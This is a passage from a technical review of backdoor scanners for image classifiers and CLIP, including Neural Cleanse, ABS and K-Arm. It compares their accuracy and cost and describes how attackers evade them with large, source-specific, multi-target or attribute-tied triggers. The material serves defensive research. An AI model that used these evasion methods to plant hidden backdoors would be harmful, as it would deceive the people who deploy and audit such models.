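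The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with one row per network. The Neural Cleanse figures are again for the full training set.

| Network | ABS, patches and perturbations | Neural Cleanse, patches and perturbations | ABS, filters | Neural Cleanse, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | 98% | 67% | 98% | 17% |
| VGG | 98% | 60% | 97% | 33% |
| ResNet32 | 100% | 73% | 98% | 17% |
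| ResNet110 | 100% | 73% | 98% | 17% |

On the traffic-sign models, ABS scored between 98% and 100% for both kinds of trigger. Each network had six filter models, so the 17% for Neural Cleanse corresponds to one model.

Liu and colleagues present both sets of figures as detection rates, but the figures for Neural Cleanse are the share of backdoored models in which it flagged the true target label, while those for ABS are the average success rate of its inverted triggers. An average of 98% means that ABS found a working trigger in nearly every backdoored model, but it doesn't measure false positives. The success rate can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones only if clean models score clearly lower.

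On CIFAR-10, the margin between clean and backdoored models was narrow. The best inverted trigger in any of the 20 clean models succeeded 80% of the time for both Network in Network and VGG, and 60% for the two ResNets. The lowest success rate for any trigger type in the backdoored models was 90%. A cut-off between 80% and 90% would separate the two groups, but nobody could have known that before seeing the results. With only ten images available, a single image shifts a success rate by at least ten points, which is the whole gap. Among the clean VGG models, only two reached 80% and most were below 65%. Liu and colleagues traced some of the high scores to patterns resembling deer antlers.

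Clean and backdoored models' scores were further apart on other datasets. The highest score for a clean traffic-sign model was 65%, while the backdoored ones all scored at least 93%. The lowest score for any backdoored model was 77%, for one of the road-sign detectors from *BadNets*, whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. The clean detector scored 5%.

The averages also don't fully match the more detailed results. For ResNet32, ABS had a success rate of 90% on one of the seven patches and perturbations, but the reported average over all seven is 100%. This small difference doesn't affect the comparison.

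Two features of the set-up favoured ABS. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that patches of 6% are at the upper end of what Neural Cleanse can detect. They also set the maximum mask size in ABS to 6%, matching the triggers, whose size a defender wouldn't normally know. But ABS had far fewer images than Neural Cleanse and ran much faster on models with many labels.

### One neuron is enough

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron can reveal the backdoor, and this held in the models that Liu and colleagues tested. ABS found an average of two to eight compromised neurons per model, depending on the dataset and network, and a trigger constructed for any one of them was enough to reveal the backdoor. In 15 models with patch triggers, Liu and colleagues also optimised all the compromised neurons of a model together. The resulting triggers looked no better than those from one neuron, and both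 kinds had very high success rates.

ABS did less well in independent tests. Qiu and colleagues ran the released code on VGG16 and ResNet18, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. The triggers were the same small patches as in their test of Neural Cleanse, and they worked more than 99% of the time in every backdoored model. ABS could detect the backdoor when half of the training images were poisoned, but when 11% or 1.5% were, its inverted triggers did about as badly as those from clean models.

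Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning changes individual neurons drastically, so one or a few of them express the whole backdoor. With lighter poisoning, many neurons may each express part of it, and stimulating any one of them has little effect. Qiu and colleagues' results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who also used poisoning rates of 1% and 9%. But Liu and colleagues give one success rate for their three poisoning rates combined, and Qiu and colleagues found that only the best case agreed with their own results. If the reported figures are best cases, the averages of 98% to 100% are too optimistic.

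The difference may also come partly from the software. According to Liu's page for the released code, the code currently works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some network designs, so anyone testing other models has to adapt it. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the best inverted trigger succeeded on 58% of images for a clean VGG16 model on CIFAR-10 but on only 9% for a clean ResNet18 model on traffic signs, so a fixed threshold of 88% is much harder to reach for some networks than for others.

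An attacker can train a model to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still found such backdoors in Liu and colleagues' own tests after they raised the number of suspect neurons from 10 to 40, but in Qiu and colleagues' test, its scores for these models were almost the same as for clean models.

Stimulating groups of neurons would relax the assumption, and Liu and colleagues say it needs little extra code. But a layer with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and the defender would have to examine each pair for every image or find a way to guess which neurons work together. Liu and colleagues leave this to future work.

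### One trigger per label, and it works on every image

ABS also assumes that each target label has one trigger. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tested it on a backdoor that responds only if the image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square, and ABS failed to detect it. They could test ABS on only this one of their attacks, because their version of ABS ran on just one dataset and one network design. Liu and colleagues had excluded triggers that work only in combination, so the failure confirms a limit they had stated.

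The third assumption is that the trigger makes the classifier give almost any image the target label. ABS relies on this when it keeps only the smallest rise over all images. Suppose a backdoor works on 80% of images and stimulating its neuron has little effect on the rest. A defender with ten classes and one image per class compares nine images for the target label. The chance that the backdoor works on all nine is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. Otherwise, at least one image gives a small rise, and the compromised neuron may drop out of the top ten. Liu and colleagues mention an attacker who accepts an 80% success rate to be harder to detect, but they did not test one.

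Liu and colleagues tested source-specific backdoors by training one ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten triggers, each of which sends images of one class to the next class. ABS needed five additional images per label, since a trigger has no effect on images from the wrong class. It recovered nine of the ten triggers and missed the one from horse to ship. But in clean models it also found a pattern that sent all the test images of one class to "deer". A pattern that only has to work on one class is easier to find, whether or not anybody planted it, so they expect more false alarms for source-specific backdoors.

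The models of the TrojAI competition violate several of these assumptions at once. Shen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 69% for ABS on the first four rounds, excluding models with filter triggers. They were presenting a competing scanner, but Liu was one of its two lead developers. Some of the errors were false alarms. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that when ABS was allowed to construct triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted ones, it could wrongly flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models in the second round.

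## What if the trigger is large, works only on some classes, or is one of several?

Neural Cleanse flags a label when a much smaller pattern can make the classifier output that label than the other labels require. An attacker who knows this can enlarge the trigger, plant backdoors for many labels, plant several triggers for one label, or make the trigger work on only some images. Some of these changes defeat only the comparison between labels, so the defender can still inspect a recovered trigger, while others make the search for a trigger fail.

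### Large triggers

The trigger's colours and shape made little difference in Wang and colleagues' tests. They replaced the white square with randomly coloured pixels in four models, tried triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs, and detected the backdoor every time. Size mattered more. When they enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels, or from 1.6% to 25% of the image, the recovered mask grew too. Once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, the mask's norm was similar to the norms for clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

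Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit when they ran Neural Cleanse on a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse detected every backdoored model with triggers covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of the models with triggers covering 6%, and none with larger triggers.

| Dataset | Labels | Largest trigger detected | In pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 18% | about 141 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 19% | 196 |
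| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% | about 1,008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4% reliably, 6% sometimes | about 41 to 61 |

The limit depends on the size of the patterns that clean labels need. An anomaly index above 2 for an unusually small trigger means that

$$L_t<\operatorname{median}(L)-2.97\cdot\text{MAD}$$

so the largest detectable trigger grows with the median and shrinks as the clean labels become more scattered. Wang and colleagues expect clean labels to need larger patterns when a model has more classes, which fits the high limit for YouTube Face.

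MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so the gap between them probably comes from how much of the image the search has to change to imitate a class. Turning one handwritten digit into another can mean redrawing much of it, while a few pixels may be enough to suggest a wing or an antler. Tao and colleagues made a clean CIFAR-10 model classify most airplanes as dogs by changing only 3.8% of the image. A pattern that works on all classes would have to be larger, but a planted trigger covering 6% of the image is no longer clearly smaller than such a pattern. *Universal Soldier* (2023) describes a similar contrast. In a simple MNIST model, the search found the trigger for the backdoored label and class features for the others, but on GTSRB or larger datasets, strong class features may produce patterns about as small as a trigger.

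The limit applies to the recovered mask, which can be much smaller than the planted trigger, as it was for Trojan Square. So an attacker who relies on size alone to avoid detection needs a model that responds only when most of the large trigger is present.

Wang and colleagues note that people can spot a large trigger more easily. Liu and colleagues reply that nobody sees the trigger until the attack, and by then it may not matter much if people notice it. An attacker can also blend a faint pattern into the whole image. A pattern blended into a traffic sign at 20% strength has a mask norm of about 205, more than the 196 of the 14×14 square, but the sign remains readable. Qiu and colleagues point out that such transparent overlays defeat many defences.

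ABS needs a maximum mask size, although it doesn't compare sizes between labels. Liu and colleagues varied both this maximum and the planted trigger from 2% to 25% of the image on CIFAR-10. When the maximum was at least as large as the trigger, the recovered patterns worked on at least 85% of test images, and usually on all of them. With a maximum of 6%, they worked on every test image when the trigger covered 10% of the image, but on only 40% of them when it covered 25%. But the experiment covered only backdoored models, and a large maximum also makes it easier to find patterns that work on clean models, as the false alarms in the second TrojAI round showed.

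Another option is to remove the influence of ordinary class features before comparing labels. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) observes that both the trigger and the class's own features contribute to the target label's score, while only class features contribute to the other labels' scores. Suppressing class features should therefore sharply reduce the scores of clean labels but leave the trigger's contribution to the target label. This could make a weak or large trigger stand out again if the defender can separate class features from the trigger.

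### Several target labels

An attacker can also make the target label less unusual by adding more targets. Wang and colleagues gave each target label its own trigger with a different colour pattern. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors with up to 3 of 10 labels infected on MNIST, 8 of 43 on GTSRB, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. With more targets than that, the median and MAD no longer describe clean labels well enough for the test to work.

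The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label. In the traffic-sign models, with up to 13 infected labels, every infected label had a smaller mask than any clean one, and the recovered patterns looked like the planted triggers. A defender could inspect the patterns by eye even if the outlier test flags no labels.

When every label is a target, no clean label remains for comparison. Suppose a ten-class model has ten planted triggers and the recovered masks have norms of 12, 12.5, 13, 13.5, 14, 14, 14.5, 15, 15.5 and 16. The median is 14 and the MAD is 1, so the smallest mask has an index of only 1.3 and the model passes as clean. If a comparable clean model needs masks of around 100 pixels, all ten norms are suspiciously small, but the defender can't know that without a clean model or another outside standard.

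The MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig networks each learned a trigger for every label without losing accuracy on clean images. In the YouTube Face network, the average attack success rate fell noticeably once more than about 200 labels had triggers.

Expected transferability judges each label separately, so it doesn't need a clean label for comparison, but it still depends on the search. Xiang and colleagues say a main reason they missed some backdoors is that the search doesn't always recover the key features of the attacker's pattern.

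A defender can also repair the model without deciding whether it is backdoored. Wang and colleagues planted a trigger for each of the 43 traffic-sign labels, then retrained the model to ignore all the recovered patterns. The average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

### Several triggers for one label

Using several triggers for the same label affects repair more than detection. One small trigger is enough to make the label stand out. But the size penalty makes the search unlikely to include a second trigger in the mask, so a single run returns only one, and a repair based on that run may miss the others.

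Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one label in a traffic-sign classifier. Each trigger was a white 4×4 square in a different position (the four corners, the four edges and the centre), and each worked more than 90% of the time. One run of Neural Cleanse found and removed only one of them. The team then repeated the search on each repaired model, and after three rounds all nine triggers worked less than 5% of the time. The same procedure reduced success rates to below 1% on MNIST, below 5% on YouTube Face and below 4% on PubFig.

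Three rounds were probably enough for nine triggers because the squares differed only in position, so teaching the model to ignore one also weakened others. Nine unrelated patterns might need more rounds. A defender can't measure the success rate of triggers that the search hasn't found, so a clean result after one round doesn't show that the repair is complete. The diversity penalty that Hu and colleagues added to their search could help find the remaining triggers, since it steers later runs away from patterns already found.

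### Source-specific backdoors

A source-specific backdoor makes the search itself fail when the defender pools images from all classes. Suppose a sticker makes the classifier read stop signs as speed limits but has no effect on the other 41 non-target classes. If each class contributes the same number of images, the sticker works on 1/42 of them, or 2.4%, while Neural Cleanse requires a trigger to work on 99%. Even a sticker that worked on 41 of the 42 classes would reach only 97.6%.

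The search then has to find a pattern that also moves all the other classes. Let $\delta_{s\to t}$ be the size of the smallest pattern that sends images of class $s$ to label $t$. A pattern that works on every class must work on each one separately, so

$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\ge\;\max_{s\neq t}\,\delta_{s\to t}$$

A trigger reconstructed from images pooled across classes must be at least as large as the one the hardest class needs. A backdoor that works only on stop signs makes $\delta_{\text{stop}\to t}$ small, but it lowers that maximum only if stop signs were the hardest class. Otherwise, the target label looks about as hard to reach as it would in a clean model.

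Source-specific triggers are also harder to find in the network's internal features. According to *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), Tang and others found that these features clearly separate triggered images from clean ones when the backdoor is universal, but that the two groups overlap heavily when it is source-specific.

Searching each source-target pair separately restores the signal. The defender uses only images of class $s$ and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify them as $t$. For the attacked pair, that pattern is no larger than the trigger. The number of searches grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. Wang and colleagues tested this on one MNIST model with a backdoor for a single pair of digits. They report that the outlier test, comparing pairs instead of labels, found the backdoor and that repair succeeded, but they give no figures. The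 evidence is weak because it comes from one model on the simplest dataset.

Xiang and colleagues' 2019 detector for faint triggers uses the same pairwise search, so it can identify the source class as well as the target. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) describes a detector for visible triggers that requires no assumptions about the trigger's shape or location and allows any number of source classes, from one to all but the target.

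Pairwise search also raises more false alarms, because a small pattern is enough to make a clean model confuse some pairs of classes, like the "deer" pattern that misled ABS. Detectors therefore need a criterion besides size to tell planted triggers from natural ones.

K-Arm, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, tests for symmetry by searching for a small pattern in both directions before it accepts a pair of classes as suspicious. If two classes resemble each other, one small pattern usually turns the first into the second, and another does the reverse. In a clean TrojAI model, for example, the search found a small pattern that sent sign class 4 to class 20 and resembled the symbol in the middle of class 20. The reverse pattern was about as small. In a backdoored model with a trigger from class 13 to class 1, sending class 1 to class 13 was much harder. An attacker could try to evade K-Arm's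 check by planting a backdoor in each direction.

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, look at whether a pattern found for one pair also works on others. They consider attacks in which one trigger affects any number of source classes, each with its own target. This includes the digit-shifting network in *BadNets*, which a pooled search can't handle even though the trigger works on every class, because it sends each class to a different label. For two pairs $a_i=(s_i,t_i)$ and $a_j=(s_j,t_j)$, they define the transferability

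$$T_{a_i a_j}=P\big(f(\delta_{a_i}(X))=t_j\,\big|\,X\text{ from class }s_j\big)$$

Here $\delta_{a_i}(X)$ is the image $X$ with the pattern recovered for pair $a_i$ applied. Suppose a trigger sends cats to "dog" and frogs to "ship". The pattern recovered from the cats should also send frogs to "ship", because it activates the same backdoor. There is no reason to expect this from a natural pattern that makes cats look like dogs, such as a dog's nose.

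The method looks for a group of source-target pairs whose patterns transfer well within the group but poorly to pairs outside it, and tests whether the group's patterns are unusually small. It doesn't need clean models for comparison. Xiang, Xiong and Li prove that, under ideal conditions, patterns for backdoored pairs transfer to other backdoored pairs at least as well as to clean ones. They report that the method's average accuracy was 17, 4 and 8 percentage points higher than the best competing detectors' on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The method also works in practice on backdoors with only one source-target pair, even though there is no second planted pair for the pattern to transfer to. They attribute this to "collateral damage", the tendency of a backdoor to affect pairs that the attacker didn't choose.

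### Backdoors tied to a shared attribute

Even a pairwise search assumes that the trigger works on nearly all images of a source class. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) break this assumption in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* with a backdoor that needs both the trigger and an attribute unrelated to the class. For example, a white square makes a traffic-sign classifier predict the target label only if it is also raining in the image. For a face classifier, the attribute can be eyeglasses. In one set of traffic-sign models, the trigger worked on 99.2% of rainy images but only 0.6% of the others.

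If a fifth of the images in every class show rain, the square works on about a fifth of every class. Splitting the images by class doesn't help, because the search still has to change how the model classifies the dry images in each group.

Ma and colleagues trained 20 such models, half on rainy traffic signs and half on faces with eyeglasses. They ran Neural Cleanse 20 times on each, and it missed the backdoor every time. The average anomaly index was between 1.55 and 1.72, and the recovered patterns didn't resemble the white square in appearance or position. ABS also failed in all four settings. MM-BD, a detector that doesn't reconstruct triggers, missed three of ten traffic-sign models and all ten in a second set whose triggers worked only about 90% of the time.

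The team also tested MOTH, a repair method that reconstructs triggers for selected pairs of classes and retrains the model against them. On MNIST, with black paper as the attribute, the triggers still worked at least 94.7% of the time after the repair. In one of the two traffic-sign settings, MOTH removed the backdoor completely, but the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 98.2% to 47.4%.

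A defender who guessed the attribute could run the search on rainy images alone, which should restore the signal for the same reason that pairwise search does. But the defender has no fixed list of attributes to search, as there is for classes, because an attacker can choose any attribute that appears in the images.

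## What does it cost to scan a model with many classes?

Trigger inversion is slow because the defender doesn't know the target label and has to run a separate search for every candidate. A model with $N$ classes needs $N$ searches for universal backdoors. A search on images pooled across classes can miss source-specific backdoors, so the defender also has to search every ordered pair of source and target class, which takes $N(N-1)$ searches.

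Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse took an average of 14.6 seconds per label on the YouTube Face model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels, using one graphics card. The next table uses the same time per label to estimate scan times for other models.

| Classes | Time for all labels | Pairs | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 minutes | 90 | 22 minutes |
| 43 | 10 minutes | 1,806 | 7.3 hours |
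| 1,000 | 4.1 hours | 999,000 | 169 days |
| 1,283 | 5.2 hours | 1,644,806 | 278 days |

The times for pairs are rough, since a search for one pair uses images from a single class and may finish sooner. For most models of practical interest, 14.6 seconds is too low. The YouTube Face network has only eight layers and takes images of 55×47 pixels. Larger networks and images slow down the search, because each step runs every batch of images forwards and backwards through the network. For the face models from the Trojan Attack, with 2,622 labels and images of 224×224 pixels, Wang's team gives a time of up to 17 days for a full scan, or about nine minutes per label. Shen and colleagues needed 221,000 seconds (61 hours) to run Neural Cleanse on a 1,000-class ImageNet model, or 221 seconds per label. At that speed, the 999,000 pairs would take seven years. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model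 Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) give more than eight days for a model with 250 classes, or about 46 minutes per label. These measurements used different hardware and settings, so they show only how widely scan times can vary.

Searches for different labels don't depend on each other, so a defender can spread them over many graphics cards. A hundred cards would cut 169 days to less than two, but the total computation and the bill for it would stay the same.

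### Stopping most searches early

Wang and colleagues noticed that a search finds an approximate trigger within its first few steps and spends the remaining steps refining it. For models with many labels, they therefore run every search briefly, rank the labels by mask size, and complete the search only for the most promising labels.

On YouTube Face, Neural Cleanse compared the 100 labels with the smallest masks after each step with the 100 from the previous step. After the first ten steps, about 80 labels appeared in both lists. It ends this phase when the overlap has stayed above 50 labels for ten steps in a row, then runs the full search on the top 100 labels and another 100 chosen at random. The random labels give the anomaly index a baseline for how large a mask ordinary labels need. Without them, the target would be compared only with labels that have unusually small masks, and it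 would stand out less.

The short phase took 35 minutes and the full searches another 44, so the scan took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. The short phase kept the infected label, whose rank had settled after about 12 steps.

The short phase still has to run on every label, at about 1.6 seconds each. At that rate, the short phase alone would take about 19 days for the 999,000 ordered pairs of classes in a 1,000-class model.

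Early ranking can also discard the right label. Shen's team describes a backdoored model with 14 classes from the second TrojAI round, where the time limit allowed full searches for only five labels. After ten steps, the target label's mask was still larger than most of the others, so the scan dropped it. Over the first four rounds, scans using this shortcut classified an average of only 58% of the models correctly. Stricter settings don't explain the poor result, because Shen's team kept the top 20% of labels or pairs in most of these tests, while Wang's team kept the top 8% plus a random sample. The YouTube Face test used one model with one small, universal trigger, and the target's rank settled early.

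For scanning pairs of source and target classes, Wang and colleagues propose a divide-and-conquer algorithm that would multiply the number of searches in a label scan by $\log N$ instead of $N$. With 1,000 classes and logarithms to base 2, that means about 10,000 searches, or 40 hours at 14.6 seconds each. They don't describe the steps, and they leave evaluation to future work. The obvious version would pool the source classes into two halves, search for a small trigger for each, and keep halving the group with the smaller trigger. But the hardest class in a group determines the trigger size, so a backdoor that works only on stop signs would barely change the result for a group of 500 classes. Trigger size would therefore be a poor guide to which half to keep until the groups were very small.

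### K-Arm: labels as slot machines

K-Arm, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, also divides computing time unequally between labels, but it keeps revising the division as the searches progress. The idea comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of coins to play several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, while playing all of them equally wastes coins on bad ones.

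In K-Arm, each machine, or arm, is a search for one trigger. A model with $N$ classes has $N$ arms for universal backdoors and $N(N-1)$ for pairs, so

$$K=N+N(N-1)=N^2$$

A five-class model has 25 arms and a 1,000-class model has a million. Playing an arm means running one round of its search, which uses a mask, a pattern and a size penalty, as in Neural Cleanse. A round ends successfully when it finds a trigger that works on at least 99% of the clean images and is smaller than the arm's previous one. It fails if it finds none within ten epochs (passes through the clean images).

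The scan first gives every arm two rounds, which Shen's team calls the warm-up. After that, it plays one arm at a time and chooses the next one by its reward:

$$A(l)=\frac{\lVert M_1(l)\rVert_1-\lVert M(l)\rVert_1}{\text{tm}(l)}+\frac{\beta}{\lVert M(l)\rVert_1}$$

$M_1(l)$ is the first working mask that the search found for arm $l$, $M(l)$ is the current one, and $\text{tm}(l)$ is the time spent on the arm so far. The first term is the average speed at which the trigger has shrunk. The second term grows as the trigger gets smaller, and its weight $\beta$ is $10^5$. (The published formula subtracts the masks in the opposite order, which would penalise shrinking and so contradict the explanation beside it.)

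Early in the scan most triggers are large, so the second term is small and the choice of label depends mainly on how fast its trigger is shrinking. This favours a target label whose trigger starts large but shrinks quickly. Later the shrinking slows down for every label, and the second term shifts the remaining time to the labels with the smallest triggers.

In each round, the scan plays a randomly chosen arm with probability $\varepsilon=0.3$, and otherwise the arm with the highest reward. A label that did badly in the warm-up can therefore still get another round.

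The K-Arm scan stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. It then flags the model if the smallest trigger is below a fixed threshold, which is 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet. The anomaly index would be hard to use here because K-Arm leaves most searches unfinished, with masks larger than they need to be. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but the right value varies between models. Shen's team tried several values for this and the other settings on 40 models from the second TrojAI round.

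Stopping at the first small trigger makes clean models slower to scan than backdoored ones, because the scan of a clean model with no small natural trigger runs until the time limit. It also means the user learns little about any other target labels.

### An example with five labels

Suppose a model has five labels and label C is the target of a universal backdoor. To keep the example short, it has only the five universal arms. After the warm-up, each arm has run for ten seconds:

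| Label | First working trigger | Current trigger | Speed of shrinking | $\beta$ / current size | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 4,000 | 3,200 | 80 | 31 | 111 |
| C | 9,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| D | 5,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| E | 3,500 | 2,000 | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Label C has the largest trigger, so a shortcut that kept only the two labels with the smallest triggers, E and A, would miss the backdoor. K-Arm picks C next unless its random draw selects another label. With five labels, C's chance is $0.7+0.3/5$, or 76%, and each of the others has a 6% chance.

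Suppose C's trigger has shrunk to 1,000 after 30 seconds in total. Its speed is now 8,000/30, or 267, and its second term is 100, so C stays ahead with a reward of 367. After 60 seconds the trigger is down to 250. The speed has fallen to 146, but the second term has risen to 400. Since 250 is below the threshold of 300, the scan stops and flags the model.

If C had improved slowly at first, it would have depended on random draws to be selected. With five arms, a given arm has a 46% chance of being played at random at least once in ten rounds. With 1,000 arms, the chance is only about 3% even after 100 rounds. Random exploration therefore helps a neglected label only if there are few arms.

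### Removing arms before the search

A long list of arms also makes the warm-up slow, since every arm gets two rounds. K-Arm therefore removes unpromising arms first, using only the model's logits on clean images.

This pre-screening relies on a side effect of poisoning. The attacker's poisoned images still show frogs, trucks and ships, but all of them carry the target label. The network therefore weakly associates the target label with the features of other classes, and that label's logit tends to be fairly high even on clean images of those classes. K-Arm keeps a universal arm if its label's logit is among the top 25% of labels on at least 65% of the clean images. In a model with 20 labels, the label has to be among the top five on at least 65 of 100 images. The arm for a pair has to pass the same test on at least 90% of the source class's images.

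Pre-screening runs the images through the network once, which takes far less time than a search. On ImageNet, it reduced the 1,000 universal arms to 20, and K-Arm still classified all 14 test models correctly. Pre-screening makes little sense for models with very few classes. With five classes, the top quarter of labels is about one label, and the highest logit on a clean image normally belongs to the image's own class. Shen's team reports no pre-screening results for the first TrojAI round, whose models have five classes.

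For pairs, the test also keeps classes that resemble each other, because a picture of a truck normally gives "car" a high logit in a clean model too. K-Arm deals with these pairs through its symmetry check. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, it replaces the reward with a ratio:

$$A(s,t)=\frac{\text{reward for turning }s\text{ into }t}{\text{reward for turning }t\text{ into }s}$$

Once both triggers have stopped shrinking, the ratio is approximately the size of the reverse trigger divided by the size of the forward one. If turning stop signs into speed limit signs takes a trigger of size 150 and the reverse takes 3,000, the ratio is about 20 and the scan spends more time on the pair. If both directions take between 150 and 180, the ratio is close to 1 and the pair gets less time.

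### What K-Arm gains in time and accuracy

Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on models from the first four TrojAI rounds, using 3,231 from the training sets, where the team knew which models had backdoors, and 820 from the competition's hidden test sets. The table averages the training-set results over rounds 2 to 4, excluding models with photo-filter triggers, which some of the other scanners don't support.

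| Method | Accuracy | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | more than 8 hours |
| Neural Cleanse with early stopping | 55% | 58 minutes |
| ABS | 71% | 19 minutes |
| K-Arm | 79% | 30 minutes |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 78% | 2.3 minutes |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | 90% | 4.6 minutes |

The 57% figure for Neural Cleanse appears only in the paper's text. The detailed results list Neural Cleanse as taking more than 30,000 seconds per model in each of these rounds.

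The last three rows show what each part of K-Arm contributes. Revising the choice of labels makes it about twice as fast as Neural Cleanse with early stopping and raises accuracy by 24 points, but without pre-screening K-Arm is still slower than ABS. Most of the speed comes from pre-screening, which cuts the time by a factor of about 13 and lowers accuracy by one point. The symmetry check provides most of the remaining gain in accuracy but doubles the time.

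K-Arm saves less time on models with fewer classes. On the five-class models of the first round, it took 276 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 624, only 2.3 times as long. K-Arm was also more accurate on these models, at 90% against 72%. Shen and colleagues say this is partly because Neural Cleanse also optimizes heavily for clean labels and so finds more small natural triggers.

K-Arm can still miss the target label. In a test on 100 backdoored models from each round, the true target had the smallest trigger in 60–70% of the models after the warm-up and in about 90% by the end. In the other 10%, the true target never stood out from the other labels.

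The competition server allowed an average of 864 seconds per model in the first round and 600 in the next three. K-Arm took 201 to 290 seconds, while Neural Cleanse ran out of time in every round. K-Arm met the programme's accuracy target in three of the four rounds, although the K-Arm paper's introduction claims it did so in all four. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* states that K-Arm took 62–99% less time than ABS and Neural Cleanse.

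The evidence for 1,000 classes comes from two much smaller experiments on ImageNet. One used seven models with universal backdoors from the Trojan Attack, and the other used six with source-specific backdoors from the hidden trigger attack. Shen's team added seven clean models to each group.

| Method | Universal: accuracy | Universal: time | Source-specific: accuracy | Source-specific: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
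| Neural Cleanse | 71% | 61 hours | – | did not finish |
| Neural Cleanse with early stopping | 64% | 12 hours | 54% | 48 hours |
| ABS | 100% | 82 minutes | 100% | 108 hours |
| K-Arm | 88% | 5.3 hours | 85% | 24 hours |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 100% | 3.7 minutes | 85% | 33 minutes |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | – | – | 100% | 67 minutes |

For universal backdoors, K-Arm with pre-screening was almost 1,000 times as fast as Neural Cleanse and about 20 times as fast as ABS. A method with a perfect score on 14 models could still have a true accuracy as low as 81%.

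The times for source-specific backdoors are harder to interpret. K-Arm without pre-screening took 86,000 seconds, or less than a tenth of a second for each of the 999,000 pairs. That seems too short for two rounds of search on a large network, so the scan may have covered only some of the pairs.

An attacker can try to defeat pre-screening by lowering the target label's logit on clean images. Shen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with penalties of different strengths on this logit. A weak penalty changed nothing. At a strength of 10, pre-screening kept the target label in 80% of cases and K-Arm detected 70% of the backdoors, but the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 80% to 71%. At 100, detection fell to 40% and accuracy to 66%, while the trigger still worked 93% of the time. A buyer who knows roughly what accuracy to expect would probably notice this drop in accuracy. The team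 didn't test attacks on the reward or the search.

### ABS: a cost that grows with neurons

ABS avoids the loop over labels, because stimulating a neuron shows its effect on all labels at once and only the ten most suspicious neurons need a trigger search. Its cost therefore depends mainly on the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues measured the running times of ABS and Neural Cleanse with one image per label:

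| Dataset and network | Labels | ABS: stimulation | ABS: total | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 10 | 270 s | 1,270 s | 1,370 s |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 43 | 480 s | 1,580 s | 50,400 s |
| ImageNet, VGG | 1,000 | 4,320 s | 4,920 s | did not finish |
| Face recognition, VGG | 2,622 | 18,000 s | 18,300 s | not finished after 96 hours |

With ten labels, ABS was barely faster than Neural Cleanse on ResNet110. On the same type of network trained on traffic signs, ABS took 26 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 14 hours. For the two VGG networks, which have millions of neurons, stimulating the neurons took almost all of ABS's time, and the trigger searches took ten minutes or less.

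The number of labels still affects how long ABS takes, because it uses one image per label and repeats the stimulation for each image. This may partly explain why the face model took four times as long to scan as the ImageNet model. Liu and colleagues suggest a quick test that would discard uninteresting neurons before the stimulation, much as K-Arm discards labels. Source-specific backdoors remove much of the speed advantage, as in Shen's ImageNet experiment, where scanning took 108 hours.

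### Shorter searches

A defender can also search every class but use less computation for each search. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. It scans versions of CLIP that an outside provider has adapted to a customer's task by training a small extra network, where the provider can hide a backdoor.

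For each class $t$, their method looks for one faint change $\delta$ to the whole image:

$$\min_{\delta}\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\Big[l_t(x+\delta)-\max_{c\neq t}l_c(x+\delta)\Big],\qquad |\delta|\le\tfrac{4}{255}\ \text{for every colour value}$$

Here $l_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. The objective widens the gap between the target class and its strongest rival and ignores the other classes. The limit on $\delta$ is fixed, so the search, unlike Neural Cleanse, doesn't need to adjust a size penalty. It makes one pass through 1,000 unlabelled images, or about 32 steps. The method then checks whether one class has an unusually high success rate and an unusually low loss, rather than comparing trigger sizes.

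CLIP-Inspector scanned 50 classes in less than an hour on an A100 graphics card. Neural Cleanse took six hours, and the search by Tao and colleagues that drops the mask took eight, mostly because both made five passes through the images. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

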